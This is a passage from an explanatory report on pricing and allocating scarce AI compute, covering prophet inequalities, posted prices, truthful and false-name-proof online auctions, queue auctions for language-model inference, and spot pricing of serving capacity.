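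This test can be too generous to large requests, because λ measures the loss of one unit, and the loss per unit grows as a job displaces better customers. A job that needs 60 GPU-days would displace the 10 worth 8 each and the 50 worth 10 each, for a total loss of 580. A batch job of this size worth 500 would pass the test but leave the company 80 worse off. If the job can run in parts, the company can apply the test to one part at a time and raise the price as its capacity fills.

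Jiang and colleagues prove that the best guarantee against their benchmark is about 32% when a single request can take up the entire capacity. That is still far better than the guarantee of less than 4% that Babaioff and colleagues report when requests arrive in random order and there is no forecast. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that when all requests are the same size, the company should spread them so that every cluster keeps a little room. When sizes vary, it should fill some clusters completely and keep others nearly empty, since a large job cannot use small gaps in several clusters.

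### Posting the cut-off as a price

So far the company has seen each request's value on arrival. In practice only the requester knows it, and has reason to exaggerate if the company asks. The company can avoid asking by turning the cut-off into a *posted price*, a take-it-or-leave-it price announced before the requester reports anything. At a price of 0.375, a requester who values the block at 0.6 buys it and one who values it at 0.3 does not, just as if the company had seen both values and applied the cut-off. Nothing the requester says can change the price. A requester can misrepresent a value only by buying at a price above it or declining a price below it, and either choice leaves the requester worse off. For requests of different sizes, the company posts λ as a price per GPU-day.

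In economic terms, the T part of the proof is the company's revenue and the surplus is what buyers gain beyond the price. The prophet inequality therefore guarantees their sum, not revenue alone. In the three-request example, a price of 0.375 brings in revenue of 0.355 and leaves buyers a surplus of 0.296. A company that cared only about revenue would charge 0.63 and earn 0.472, but the total value would fall from 0.651 to 0.611.

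The falling cut-offs of backward induction are harder to post, because a requester who sees prices of 0.625, 0.5 and 0 will try to come last. With a fixed price, nobody can get a better price by changing when they arrive, which Chawla and colleagues count as an advantage, although those who come early are still less likely to find the capacity sold out. In the example, the best fixed price gives the company about 5% less value than backward induction.

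A posted price does not account for harm, however, because buyers compare it only with their own gain. If the company could assess benefit minus harm, B − H, for each request on arrival, it could apply a cut-off to that difference, and the proof would still hold because the company could reject any request below the cut-off. A provider that instead sells access to a dangerous model at a posted price has to vet requesters before quoting them the price.

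### A wrong forecast or a sudden surge

Anthropic, for example, greatly underestimated its growth in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). If the plan was also an annual rate, demand should have multiplied by about 1.8 in those three months but instead multiplied by about 3, ending the quarter almost 70% above plan.

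The loss from such an error depends on how values are spread. Suppose a company with 100 blocks expects 1,000 requests, each equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1, and posts a price of 0.9 so that about 100 requesters will buy. If 1,680 requests come, the blocks sell out about 60% of the way through the month. The average buyer values a block at 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best hundred requesters, so the company loses only about 2% of the value it could have achieved. But if a few requests are worth far more than the rest, so that the share worth more than x is 1/x² for any x above 1, the same underestimate of demand loses about 23%. The loss is larger still if the most urgent requests tend to come late in the month, after the blocks have sold out.

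Simulations of revenue management, which airlines use to price seats, show the same danger. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) tested "bid prices", the industry's name for shadow prices, under demand that differed from the forecast. When demand was much higher than expected, the shortfall from the best possible revenue quickly became very large. Very low demand was easier to handle because the right bid price is then usually zero. The method that worked best under high demand raised prices steeply when bookings were ahead of schedule and lowered them when bookings fell behind.

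Ghuge, Singla and Wang (2025), in *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation*, prove guarantees for a rule of this type. The company multiplies its starting price by

exp(δ × (units used so far − units it planned to use by now)),

where δ sets how strongly the price reacts. They choose δ to be roughly 1/(εB), where B is the capacity and ε is the share of the best possible value that the company is prepared to lose. With 1,000 units and a tolerated loss of 10%, δ is about 0.01. If the company has used 100 units more than planned, the price rises to 2.7 times its starting level. At 200 units over plan, it rises to 7.4 times, and at 100 units under plan it falls to 37%. Since the price grows exponentially, it almost certainly becomes too high for any buyer before the capacity runs out.

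The rule also works when some requests follow no forecast, even if an opponent chooses their values and timing. If the ordinary requests arrive in random order, the company still gets nearly all the value it could have got from them alone. But these results require capacity that is large compared with any single request. To keep the loss to 10%, capacity must be at least on the order of a hundred times the largest request, so the rule suits a cloud company with thousands of small customers much better than a laboratory with three clusters to lend.

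A company may also be unwilling to let prices follow demand. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its customers' usage at peak hours. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, explained that raising prices could be dangerous for AI companies competing fiercely for users. Usage limits save capacity but hold back urgent jobs as much as trivial ones.

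### Protecting a single place against a bad forecast

With one place to fill, the company cannot learn much from its own sales. Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, note that the rule with the 74.5% guarantee secures no fixed share if the forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. For example, if every request is worth a thousand times more than expected, they all clear the cut-off and the company takes the first one, which is no better than a random pick. The secretary rule secures 37% whether the forecast is right or wrong, but it makes no use of a good forecast.

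Kehne and Kesselheim combine the two rules. In the first phase, the company rejects every request. In the second, it accepts a request only if it is the best so far and clears a cut-off taken from the forecast. In the third, it drops the cut-off and accepts any request that is the best so far. Suppose the company wants at least 25% of the prophet's value however bad the forecast is. By their formula, it should reject everything during the first 12% of the process and drop the cut-off after 70%. It then secures 64% of the prophet's value if the forecast is right. Choosing at random between the two original rules, with the same 25% protection, would secure only 49%. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025), written independently, uses the same three phases but lowers the cut-off during the second to get a better balance between the two guarantees.

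A nearly correct forecast can also lead to a large loss of value. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Dütting and Kesselheim that, with n requests whose values run from 0 to 1, an error of ε in the forecast distribution can reduce the value obtained by as much as nε. The error adds up because the same small mistake can apply to every request. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, and the company's forecast leaves breakthroughs out. The forecast is wrong by one percentage point for each request, but there is a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough among the hundred, and the company may already have given the place to another request.

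### Setting a cut-off from a log

A provider often has a list of past requests but no reliable distribution. If it has one past value for each request it expects, it can use the highest as its cut-off. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally* proves that this rule guarantees half of the prophet's average value, the same share that full knowledge of the distributions guarantees. Zhang also shows that, for any level of value, the provider is at least half as likely as the prophet to exceed it. In the three-request example, the rule yields 0.411 on average, or 55% of the prophet's value, compared with 0.651 for a cut-off of 0.375. The rule yields less because half the time no new request reaches the highest past value.

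More data help when all requests have the same distribution. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of the literature, a log with one past value for each expected request is enough to secure 67%, and a log several times longer gets close to the full 74.5%. But if the log is tiny compared with the number of requests to come, as when a provider launches a new kind of model, no rule can guarantee more than the 37% that the secretary rule achieves without any data.

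When capacity is large, Ghuge and colleagues' method requires only one past request for each expected request, even if requests differ from hour to hour. Last month's log would be enough if each request in it came from the same distribution as its counterpart this month. The company uses the log to estimate how many units it should have sold by each point in the month, and the price formula corrects for moderate errors in those estimates.

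## Requesters who misstate their value, their timing or their number

A provider that sets its price from a forecast doesn't need requesters to be honest, because nothing they say changes the price. Without a forecast, it has to learn what its capacity is worth from the requests, which gives requesters a reason to misstate what the capacity is worth to them, apply earlier or later than they otherwise would, or apply under several names. A *truthful mechanism* is an allocation and payment rule under which no requester gains by misreporting. A rule that is truthful about value may still let requesters gain by changing when they apply or by using several names.

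### Why repeating a good auction fails

For a single item sold once, the standard truthful mechanism is the Vickrey auction. Everyone bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, a bidder who bids less than their true value risks losing the item and pays no less if they win.

The auction is no longer truthful if the provider repeats it every hour. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, gives an example with an ice-cream seller that also applies to a provider renting out one chip by the hour. Requesters A and B each need one hour and can use either the first or the second. A values it at 100 and B at 80. Requester C can use only the second hour, which it values at 60. If all three bid honestly, A wins the first hour for 80 and B wins the second for 60. But A can pay less by waiting until the second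 hour to bid, so that it competes with C instead of B. B then wins the first hour for nothing, as the only bidder, and A wins the second for 60. A saves 20, while the provider's revenue falls from 140 to 60.

The provider can remove this temptation by charging each winner its *critical value*, the lowest bid with which it would have won at some point during its stay. A could have bid just over 60, lost the first hour to B and won the second, so its critical value is 60. It pays 60 whether it waits or not. Parkes explains that honesty is optimal under such payments if a higher bid or a longer stay never turns a winner into a loser, because a requester then can't lower its price by shortening its stay. But the provider may not know what to charge until the requester leaves.

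### An auction that learns from its first bidders

A provider with one cluster to lend for six months can't hold an auction every hour. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes (2004), in *Adaptive Limited-Supply Online Auctions*, turned the secretary rule into a truthful auction for this case. Bidders arrive in random order, wait for a while and leave, and the provider knows that n of them will come. It proceeds as follows:

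1. It waits until n/e bidders have arrived, rounded down, and records the highest and second-highest bids so far.
2. If the highest bidder is still present, it sells the cluster to that bidder at the second-highest bid.
3. Otherwise it sells to the next bidder who offers at least the recorded highest bid, and charges that recorded bid.

Suppose that eight bidders offer 5, 8, 3, 9, 4, 12, 6 and 7, in that order. Since 8/e is about 2.9, the provider learns from the first two bids, 5 and 8. If the bidder who offered 8 is still waiting, it gets the cluster for 5. If it has left, the provider rejects the bid of 3 and sells to the bidder who offered 9, at a price of 8. Either way, the cluster is sold before the bidder who would have paid 12 arrives.

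No bidder can improve its price by misstating its value. The bidder of 8 would still pay 5 if it bid 6, but if it bid 4 it would lose a cluster it could have had for 5. The provider fixed the price for the bidder of 9 before that bidder arrived.

Delaying does not help either. If the bidder of 8 stayed away until the learning phase ended, the provider would learn from the bids of 5 and 3 instead, and the bidder of 5 might then buy the cluster for 3. If the bidder of 5 had already left, the bidder of 8 would pay 5, the same as before. A bidder who must leave before the learning phase ends cannot win with any bid, and waiting would not help because the cluster would be worthless to it by then.

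The proof requires that nobody can report arriving earlier than they did. Otherwise the bidder of 12 could claim to have come second and buy the cluster for 5. Parkes defends the assumption by arguing that a requester cannot report a need before it knows of the need or of the auction. This defence is fairly weak for compute, since a firm that expects to need a cluster next spring can file a placeholder application today. A provider that wants to rely on the auction would have to reject applications that lack a worked-out project. The proof also requires that bidders cannot claim to be present for longer than they are.

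Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved competitive ratios of e for value and 4 for revenue. These correspond to guarantees of 37% of the highest value and 25% of the revenue of a Vickrey auction among all the bidders, although the revenue guarantee requires a longer learning phase than the n/e bidders above. They also showed, in a slightly more general model, that no mechanism can guarantee more than half of the value or two thirds of the revenue.

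Patience does not affect the first guarantee. Suppose the provider learns from the first fraction x of the bidders. If the highest early bidder is still present, the provider sells to that bidder, who is the highest of all with probability x. If that bidder has left, the provider follows the ordinary secretary rule, which selects the highest bidder with probability −x ln x. At x = 1/e, both probabilities equal 1/e.

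For revenue, the worst case is one in which only the two highest bids are worth much. The provider earns the second-highest value only in these cases:

- If early bidders wait, both of the top two must have come early, which has probability x².
- If early bidders leave, the second-highest must have come early and the highest late, which has probability x(1 − x).

Both probabilities are 25% if the provider learns from half of the bidders. If it learns from only 37% of them, as in the steps above, the probabilities are 14% and 23%, so it can count on no more than 14% of the Vickrey revenue. A provider that cares about revenue should therefore learn for longer than the standard rule prescribes. It would lose little value, because its chance of selling to the highest bidder would still be at least 35%.

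### Applicants who avoid going first

When there are no payments and applicants can choose when to apply, the secretary rule gives everyone a reason to avoid the start of the queue. Suppose ten teams apply for the cluster, the provider skips the first three, and no team knows how good it is compared with the others. The first three teams have no chance of getting the cluster, the fourth has a 25% chance, the fifth has 15%, and the tenth has only 3%. Each team would therefore try to apply fourth, so the order would no longer be random and the provider might wait a long time for its first application.

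Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming*, found a rule that gives every position in the arrival order the same chance of being chosen, and proved that no other rule with this property is more likely to find the best applicant. When there are many applicants, it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, compared with 37% for the classical rule.

With ten teams, the rule gives each position about a 7.1% chance of being accepted. The provider accepts the first team with that probability, and the second with probability 15% if it is better than the first. The probability of accepting a team that is the best so far rises as the process goes on. The eighth team has a one-in-eight chance of being the best so far, and there is a 51% chance that the cluster is still free when its turn comes. The chance of both is 6.3%, which is less than 7.1%, so the provider must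 sometimes accept a team that is only second-best so far.

The rule can therefore reject a strong team and later accept a weaker one, which would be hard to explain to the rejected team. It also leaves the cluster empty about 29% of the time, because automatically awarding it to the last applicant would make the last position more attractive than the rest. Buchbinder and colleagues showed that forbidding either outcome lowers the best possible success rate to 25%.

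If applicants can delay but cannot come forward early, the provider only has to make later positions no better than earlier ones. Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, found that the best success rate is then about 30%. The provider accepts a front-runner with a probability that rises from almost zero to almost one over the first 61% of positions, then accepts any front-runner. The winner pays the highest earlier bid, so it has no reason to misstate its value. A different version earns at least 3/16, or about 19%, of the revenue of a Vickrey auction among all the bidders.

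| What applicants can do about their timing | Best applicant chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the order is random | 37% |
| Arrive late or leave early, but the place is worthless to them outside their true stay | 37% |
| Delay freely | 30% |
| Move to any position | 29% |
| Move to any position, when the provider must always fill the place | 25% |

These percentages apply when there are many applicants. The 2004 auction loses nothing to strategic timing because the item is useful to each bidder only for a limited period. This assumption fits a team that needs chips before a conference deadline reasonably well, but not a company that would accept the cluster in any month of the year. With requesters like that company, the provider should expect the lower figures.

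People who cannot win may also stop applying. A bidder who must leave during the learning phase of the 2004 auction has no reason to bid, and without its bid the provider has less to learn from. Zhao, Ma and Liu (2014), in *Frugal Online Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Tasks Truthfully*, avoid this in a related problem, where a buyer pays smartphone users to collect data. They require every user to have some chance of winning, a property known as *consumer sovereignty*. The buyer sets each stage's threshold from the bids in earlier stages, instead of using one long period only for learning. This suits a provider with many small blocks of compute better than one with a single cluster.

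### One requester under several names

If ten requesters enter a lottery for one place, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters under ten identities and the other nine enter once each, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%, and each honest entrant's chance falls to about 5%. If all ten use ten identities, each has a 10% chance again, but the provider has a hundred applications to process.

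The number of identities someone will use depends on what each one costs. In an invented example, the place is worth 100 to the cheating entrant, and the tenth identity adds 2.6 percentage points to its chance of winning, so that identity is worth 2.6. The entrant will use 21 identities in total if each extra one costs 1, four if each costs 5, and only one if each costs more than about 8. Identity checks that raise this cost can therefore be useful even if a determined person can get around them.

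Auctions have the same weakness. The most general truthful mechanism for selling several items at once charges *VCG payments*, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each winner pays the loss its bid imposes on the others, which is the total value they would get without the winner minus the total value they get with it. For a single item, this is the second-highest bid.

Suppose the provider has two clusters. A rival bids 10 for the pair and has no use for just one, while a requester values each cluster at 6. If the requester bids 12 for both under one name, it wins and pays 10, the value the rival would have got without it. If it instead uses two names and bids 6 for one cluster under each, it wins both clusters again. If one of these names were absent, the rival would win the pair and get 10. With both names present, the other name gets 6. Each name therefore pays 10 − 6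 = 4, and the requester pays 8 in total.

| How the requester bids | Total payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One name, 12 for the pair | 10 | 2 |
| Two names, 6 for one cluster each | 8 | 4 |
| Two names, 10 for one cluster each | 0 | 12 |

In the last row, the requester exaggerates as well. Each fake name pays nothing, because the clusters would be worth 10 to the remaining bidders with or without its bid. A requester that valued each cluster at only 1 could do the same, and the provider would then give away for nothing a pair that the rival values at 10. Exaggerating is risky, though, because if the rival had bid 18, each name would have paid 8, and the requester would have spent 16 on clusters that it values at 12.

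Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012), in *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms*, credit Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara with discovering that bidders can manipulate VCG payments by using false names. The 2012 paper shows that bidders can also manipulate the 2004 auction this way, because the number of bidders determines when its learning phase ends. In its example, there are six bidders, so the provider learns from two. The first bidder values the item at 6 but has to leave before the second arrives. If everyone is honest, the item goes to a bidder who values it at 8 and pays 6. But the first bidder can enter a second name with a bid of almost nothing. The provider then counts two bidders, ends the learning phase and sells the item to the first bidder for the amount of that tiny bid.

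Todo and colleagues fix this by ending the learning phase at a set time. Bidding under extra names does not end the phase sooner, and a false bid can only raise the price that its owner pays. The provider needs to know how arrivals are spread over the period but not how many bidders will come. For one item and bidders who never wait, the guarantee is still 37% of the highest value. For many identical items, it is 25% of the best possible value, but the provider has no guarantee of revenue. They also simulated the one-item auction with 10 to 100 bidders who waited for random periods. As the number of bidders grew, the auction achieved about 93% of the best possible value, slightly less than the original auction did with honest bidders and a known number of them.

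With a fixed date, bidders who must leave before it can more easily see that they have no chance. Todo and colleagues suggest keeping the date secret or using a random timer that may go off early. They also show that selling each hour to the highest bidder and charging critical values is already safe against false names when each requester wants one hour. A posted price per chip-hour is safe too, because a requester pays the same total for the same hours under two names as under one.

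Todo and colleagues do not expect identity checks to solve the problem completely. A person can ask relatives, friends or colleagues to bid in their own names, perhaps for a small payment, and document checks will not detect this.

### Requests whose worth others know

So far, each requester has known what the capacity is worth to it, but sometimes another requester has information about that value. Suppose a biology team wants a cluster to screen a family of molecules, and another applicant has unpublished results suggesting that the family works. Economists call such values *interdependent*. Each requester has a private *signal*, such as those unpublished results, and the value of any request can depend on everyone's signals.

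*Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (Feldman, Mauras and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider with several different items and requesters who arrive in random order. When the provider decides on a request, it knows only the signals of those who have arrived so far. Later signals may show that it rejected the best project.

Their main condition is that values are *subadditive* over signals. This means that however the signals are split into two groups, a request's value given all of them is at most the sum of its values given each group alone. A random half of the signals then accounts for at least half of the value on average, so a provider that has seen a good part of them still has some idea of the request's value. The condition excludes projects that depend on two findings that are worthless separately.

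| Guaranteed share of the best total value, with at most one item per requester | Each requester knows its own value | Values depend on others' signals |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters report honestly | 37% | 18% |
| Requesters may lie, and the mechanism is truthful | 37% | 9% |

Interdependence halves the guaranteed share, and requiring truthfulness halves it again, under a further restriction on how the signals combine. Feldman and colleagues and earlier researchers proved these shares, but better mechanisms may exist. The model also assumes that, once a requester arrives, the provider knows exactly how the signals determine the value of its request, so only the signals are private. This is a strong assumption for a new research project. Values cannot be negative, so the model excludes signals that a request would do more harm than good.

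Requesters can also use timing to hide information from each other. Constantin, Ito and Parkes (2007), in *Online Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values*, give an example with three bidders whose signals are 600, 690 and 900. The first bidder's value is 60% of its own signal plus 40% of the highest other signal. When the third bidder's signal is known, the first bidder's value is 720, the highest of the three, and the first bidder wins. If the third bidder stays away until the first has left, the first bidder's value appears to be 636, less than the second bidder's 678. A provider that sells to a departing bidder only if that bidder has the highest value would then keep the item, and the third bidder could win it later.

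Constantin and colleagues prove that no reasonable truthful auction exists if bidders can misstate their signals, arrive late and misstate when they must leave. They call an auction reasonable if, from some time onwards, a bidder without competitors can win by reporting a good enough signal but not by reporting the worst possible one. A lone bidder who honestly reports a weak signal and loses will wish that it had exaggerated if a later arrival brings good news about the item. The provider could prevent this only by selling to every lone bidder, however weak its signal. A reasonable truthful auction does exist if the provider knows when each bidder must leave, for instance because it sets the deadlines itself. The provider must then wait until a bidder's deadline before selling to that bidder.

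### What an honest bid reveals

A truthful mechanism leads requesters to report their private gain from access honestly, but it does not stop a gang of extortionists from outbidding a hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that access to a model that finds software flaws is worth 200 to the hospital and 500 to the gang. In a Vickrey auction for one place, both bid honestly, and the gang wins and pays 200. This payment covers the hospital's lost gain, but not the losses of the gang's victims, who did not bid.

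Honest bids are also poor evidence of merit. The standard theory assumes that requesters can pay whatever access is worth to them, but a doctoral student without a budget cannot. A public body that gives compute away for this reason loses the payments that gave bidders a reason to report their value honestly.

To tell the hospital from the gang, the provider needs evidence that is harder for the gang to fake than for the hospital to supply, such as a health regulator's confirmation that the applicant runs a hospital. Asking requesters what they intend to do isn't enough, because if the hospital gets access by writing "defensive security work", the gang will write the same. The question lacks the safeguard of a Vickrey auction, where bidders have no reason to lie about their value because their bids don't set the price they pay. Raising the price of access would exclude the hospital before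 the gang, because the hospital would drop out at 200 and the gang at 500.

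## Auctions and spot prices for language-model serving capacity

Unlike the gang's bid for a tool that finds software flaws, most requests to a language model have an expected harm close to zero. When a provider's chips are busy, it mainly has to decide whose work should wait, and it can use prices to decide. Developers send their requests through an *API*, an interface that lets their programs use the model. They pay by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

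### Fixed tiers and rate limits

Providers usually sell the same model in several tiers at fixed prices. The *batch* tier is discounted and returns results within a day. The *flex* tier is also cheaper than standard service, but it is slower and may be unavailable at busy times. The *priority* tier is faster and costs more. On 31 October 2026, Zhu compared these prices on a large model router, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The median batch and flex prices were each half the standard price for the same model and provider, and the median priority price was twice the standard price.

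OpenAI launched its cheaper, slower flex tier in April 2025. AIN's *OpenAI launches Flex Processing to complete slower tasks cheaper* (2025) reported that a million input tokens for the o3 model cost $5 on flex instead of $10. OpenAI recommends the tier for tasks such as testing models and processing data in the background. Under heavy load, OpenAI may decline a flex request and return an error, according to CBorg, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory service that offers the tier to its users. OpenAI also sells a faster service, priority processing, which it renamed *Fast mode* in July 2026. It runs up to 2.5 times faster than standard service, and OpenAI sells a still faster "Ultrafast" mode for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

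Providers offer discounts because much of their capacity would otherwise be idle. Zhu reports that on one public marketplace, token volume in the busiest hour is 2.6 times that in the quietest. A fleet just large enough for the busiest hour would run at 69% of its capacity on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin. A customer who can wait until night uses chips the provider has already paid for.

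A fixed discount does not change with how busy the chips are, although DeepSeek has charged less at off-peak hours. When too much discounted work arrives, providers ration it with queues and *rate limits*, which cap how much an account may send in a given period. Providers also learn little about urgency from the tiers. A customer who would pay three times the standard price for speed and one who would pay three hundred times both buy priority, so if that tier becomes crowded, the provider cannot tell which customer values speed more.

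### An auction for places in the queue

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting requesters bid for an earlier place in the queue. Serving the highest bid first is the simplest rule, but it can slow down the whole server.

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the *prompt*, the text the requester sent, and stores the intermediate results in a memory called the *key-value cache*. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as a long article followed by different questions, the server can process that text once and use the stored results for both. But the cache is small, so if unrelated requests run in between, their results may replace the article's, and the server then has to process the article again. Requests with the same opening, or *prefix*, should therefore run one after another.

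Harris and colleagues accept this restriction and use the bids only to order the groups. The server collects waiting requests into a batch and arranges them in a tree, where prompts share a branch as long as their text is the same. It finishes one branch before starting the next, and where branches split, it takes the one with the highest average bid first.

Each requester bids what moving from last place in the batch to first is worth to them. A request that goes ahead of half the others gets half that value. Suppose group A has three requests with the same prefix and bids of 9, 2 and 1, and group B has one request with a bid of 5. From first to last, the four places in the queue are worth 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of a request's bid.

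| Order of the bids | Total value | Keeps group A together |
|---|---|---|
| 5, then 9, 2, 1 | 11.67 | yes |
| 9, 2, 1, then 5 | 10.67 | yes |
| 9, 5, 2, 1 | 13.00 | no |

B goes first because its average bid is 5 and A's is 4. Comparing the two possible orders shows why the average is the right measure. Putting A first moves each of its three requests ahead of one more request, which adds a third of their total bids of 12, or 4. Putting B first moves its one request ahead of three others, which adds its full bid of 5. The same comparison works for groups of any size, and Harris and colleagues prove that applying it at every branching gives the highest total value of any order that keeps the groups together.

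Such an order is always worth at least half of what the provider could get without grouping. Reversing any grouped order keeps the groups together, and a request that was ahead of 30% of the others is now ahead of the remaining 70%. The values of the two orders therefore add up to the sum of all bids, which is 17 in the example, so the better of the two is worth at least half of that sum. No order, grouped or not, can be worth more than the whole sum. In the example, the grouped order is worth 11.67, which is 90% of the 13 that the provider could get without grouping.

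### What the bidders pay

Harris and colleagues use VCG payments, so each requester pays the loss its bid imposes on the others. If B had bid nothing, A would have gone first and its requests would have been worth 10.67 in total. With B first, they are worth 6.67, so B pays 4. The requester that bid 9 pays 1 for delaying the two requests behind it in its group, the one that bid 2 pays 0.33, and the last pays nothing.

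The provider has to calculate these payments as if the requester had bid zero, rather than as if its request were absent. Removing the request from the back of the queue would leave the others ahead of fewer requests, which would lower their measured value. The formula would then require the provider to pay requesters who had bid zero.

The requester who values speed at 9 may resent waiting behind a bid of 5, and it could put group A first by bidding more than 12. Moving up from second place would be worth 3 to it but would raise its payment from 1 to 5, so it does better by bidding honestly.

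The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that prompts are fixed, but a requester can change its prompt. Suppose the requester who bid 9 adds a few words at the start, so that its request no longer shares a prefix with the others in group A. It then forms its own group, with an average bid of 9, and goes first. It pays 2.67 for a place worth 9 and gains 6.33, compared with 5 before. The server has to process the shared text twice, which slows everyone down. The requester may also lose a discount, because providers such as OpenAI charge less for text that is already in the cache. A provider that runs this auction would need to make that discount large enough to discourage requesters from leaving their groups.

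### The auction on a real server

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 1,024 requests waiting. The prompts included questions about encyclopedia articles, records of a coding agent in which each step makes the prompt longer, and reasoning problems that branch into several attempts. The requests' values were synthetic. In the main tests, the researchers drew each value independently from a distribution in which a few requests are worth much more than the rest, and assumed that everyone bid honestly.

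The auction raised total value by 12 to 18.6% over a server that groups requests but ignores bids, with almost no change in the average wait. It achieved about 80% of the value of serving the highest bids first without grouping. That method, however, made the average wait for the first token 2.4 times as long for the coding agent's prompts and 12 times as long for prompts that began with a long article (559 seconds instead of 46).

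These waits make the grouped order look better than its 80% score, because the score counts only a request's place in the queue, not how long it waits. Serving the highest bids first gains little for the requester in first place, while those further back may wait many minutes longer. But when the prompts were short enough to fit in the cache together, grouping saved no time and still lost 20% of the value, so a provider could switch it off in that case.

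The benefit also depends on how many requests are waiting. With batches of 32, few requests shared a prefix and the auction gained only 1%. Collecting larger batches adds little delay if the server is overloaded, since the requests would wait anyway. When requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up, raising the batch size from 64 to 512 increased the average wait from 45 to 328 seconds. The auction is therefore useful at busy hours, but at quiet hours it is harmful unless the provider releases small batches when there is no queue.

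When only one group of requests had nonzero bids, the auction roughly doubled total value compared with ignoring the bids. Harris and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, because most customers might never bother to bid. But all of these gains depend on assumed values, and a provider would have to run the auction to find out how much real customers would pay to move up a queue by a few seconds.

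### Budgets and collusion

A company that sends thousands of requests a day cannot choose each bid by hand, and honest bids may use up its budget by noon. Harris and colleagues therefore designed a bidding agent, a program that lowers all of a requester's bids by a common factor when it spends too fast. The agent bids

value / (1 + μ),

where μ starts at zero. After each batch, μ rises in proportion to any overspending and falls in proportion to any underspending, though never below zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 10 per batch and that μ changes by 0.05 for each unit of difference. If the agent pays 14 in the first batch, μ becomes 0.2 and it bids 83% of its values. If it then pays 8, μ falls to 0.1 and it bids 91%. When conditions are stable, the agent's total shortfall from the best bids it could have chosen in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number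 of batches, so the shortfall per batch shrinks over time.

If every agent lowers its bids by the same factor, the order stays the same, but it can change when some budgets are tighter than others. In the earlier example, an agent that bid 3.5 for B instead of 5 would fall behind group A's average of 4, and total value would drop from 11.67 to 10.67. In a simulation where half the requesters had only half the money they would have spent on honest bids, total value was about 91% of the value of the best grouped order for article questions and 93% for the coding agent.

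Harris and colleagues leave collusion for future research. In the example, the requesters who bid 2 and 1 could agree to bid almost nothing. The order would stay the same, but the requester who bid 9 would no longer pay for delaying them. That requester would save 1 and could share some of it with them. B would also save 1 because group A's bids had fallen. The provider's revenue would drop from 5.33 to about 3. Strangers who use the same API would find this hard to arrange, but an intermediary that bids for many customers could do it easily.

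### Spot prices for work that can wait

The auction ranks work already in the queue, while a *spot price*, which the provider changes with conditions, affects how much work arrives. Zhu models a provider that runs several language models on a shared fleet of chips. The provider charges a fixed price for immediate service and a spot price for work that it may interrupt but must finish by a deadline. Every 15 minutes, it sets new spot prices and decides how many copies of each model to keep loaded.

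Fast service uses more capacity per token than slower service. A chip generates text for many requests at once, and each additional request raises its total output but slows every reply. Zhu's medium-sized model takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.12 milliseconds per request to add one token to every reply. If the provider promises each request 50 tokens a second, each step may take at most 20 milliseconds, so one copy of the model can handle 83 requests and produces about 4,200 tokens a second in total. Without this promise, it can handle 256 requests, the most that fit in its memory, and produces about 6,300. Each token served at the promised speed therefore uses capacity that could have produced 1.51 tokens without the promise. The figure is 1.24 for Zhu's small model and 1.40 for the large one.

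To find the best spot price, Zhu assumes that buyers of patient work value a token at anything between zero and the price of immediate service, with all values equally common. Nobody would pay more, because they could then buy immediate service. Suppose that immediate service costs 10 per unit and that serving one more unit of patient work costs the provider c. At a spot price of p, its profit is proportional to

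(p − c) × (10 − p),

because it earns p − c on each unit and the number of buyers falls steadily to zero as p approaches 10. The profit is zero at p = c and at p = 10, and it is highest halfway between them. A cost of 0 therefore gives a price of 5, and a cost of 6 gives a price of 8.

The cost c includes electricity and the shadow prices of chips and power. When demand is low, c is close to zero, so the best spot price is half the price of immediate service, which is what most batch and flex tiers charge. Zhu warns that this match depends on the assumption about buyers' values. The rule also assumes that the provider has no competitors for its spare capacity, whereas a seller on a competitive exchange would charge only c.

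When capacity is tight, half price is too low for the provider. Suppose customers would take 100 units if patient work were free, but the provider can serve only 20, which makes c equal to 6. The provider can keep the price at 5 and use a rate limit, or raise the price to 8.

| | Price of 5 with a rate limit | Price of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Units that customers want | 50 | 20 |
| Units served | 20 | 20 |
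| Average value of a served unit | 7.5 | 9 |
| Total value | 150 | 180 |
| Provider's revenue | 100 | 160 |
| Buyers' gain after paying | 50 | 20 |

If willing buyers are served at random under the rate limit, the higher price raises total value by 30, but the provider gains 60 and the buyers as a group lose 30.

A longer deadline lowers these peaks, because the provider can do the work at the cheapest time before the deadline. For the medium model on a busy day, Zhu found that the highest spot price was 78% of the price of immediate service when work had to finish within 15 minutes, 68% within an hour and 53% within four hours. High demand for one model also raises the spot prices of the others, because the models share chips. When Zhu raised the demand for immediate use of the large model by half at the busiest hour, the spot prices of the other two models rose by 31%, though demand for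 them had not changed.

Selling spare capacity also makes it cheaper for the provider to hold a reserve for sudden demand. In one of Zhu's examples, the best reserve without a spot market left a 6 to 8% chance that immediate demand would exceed capacity. Once the provider could sell the unused reserve at a moderate price, the best reserve was larger and the chance fell to between 3 and 4%.

### A simulated week

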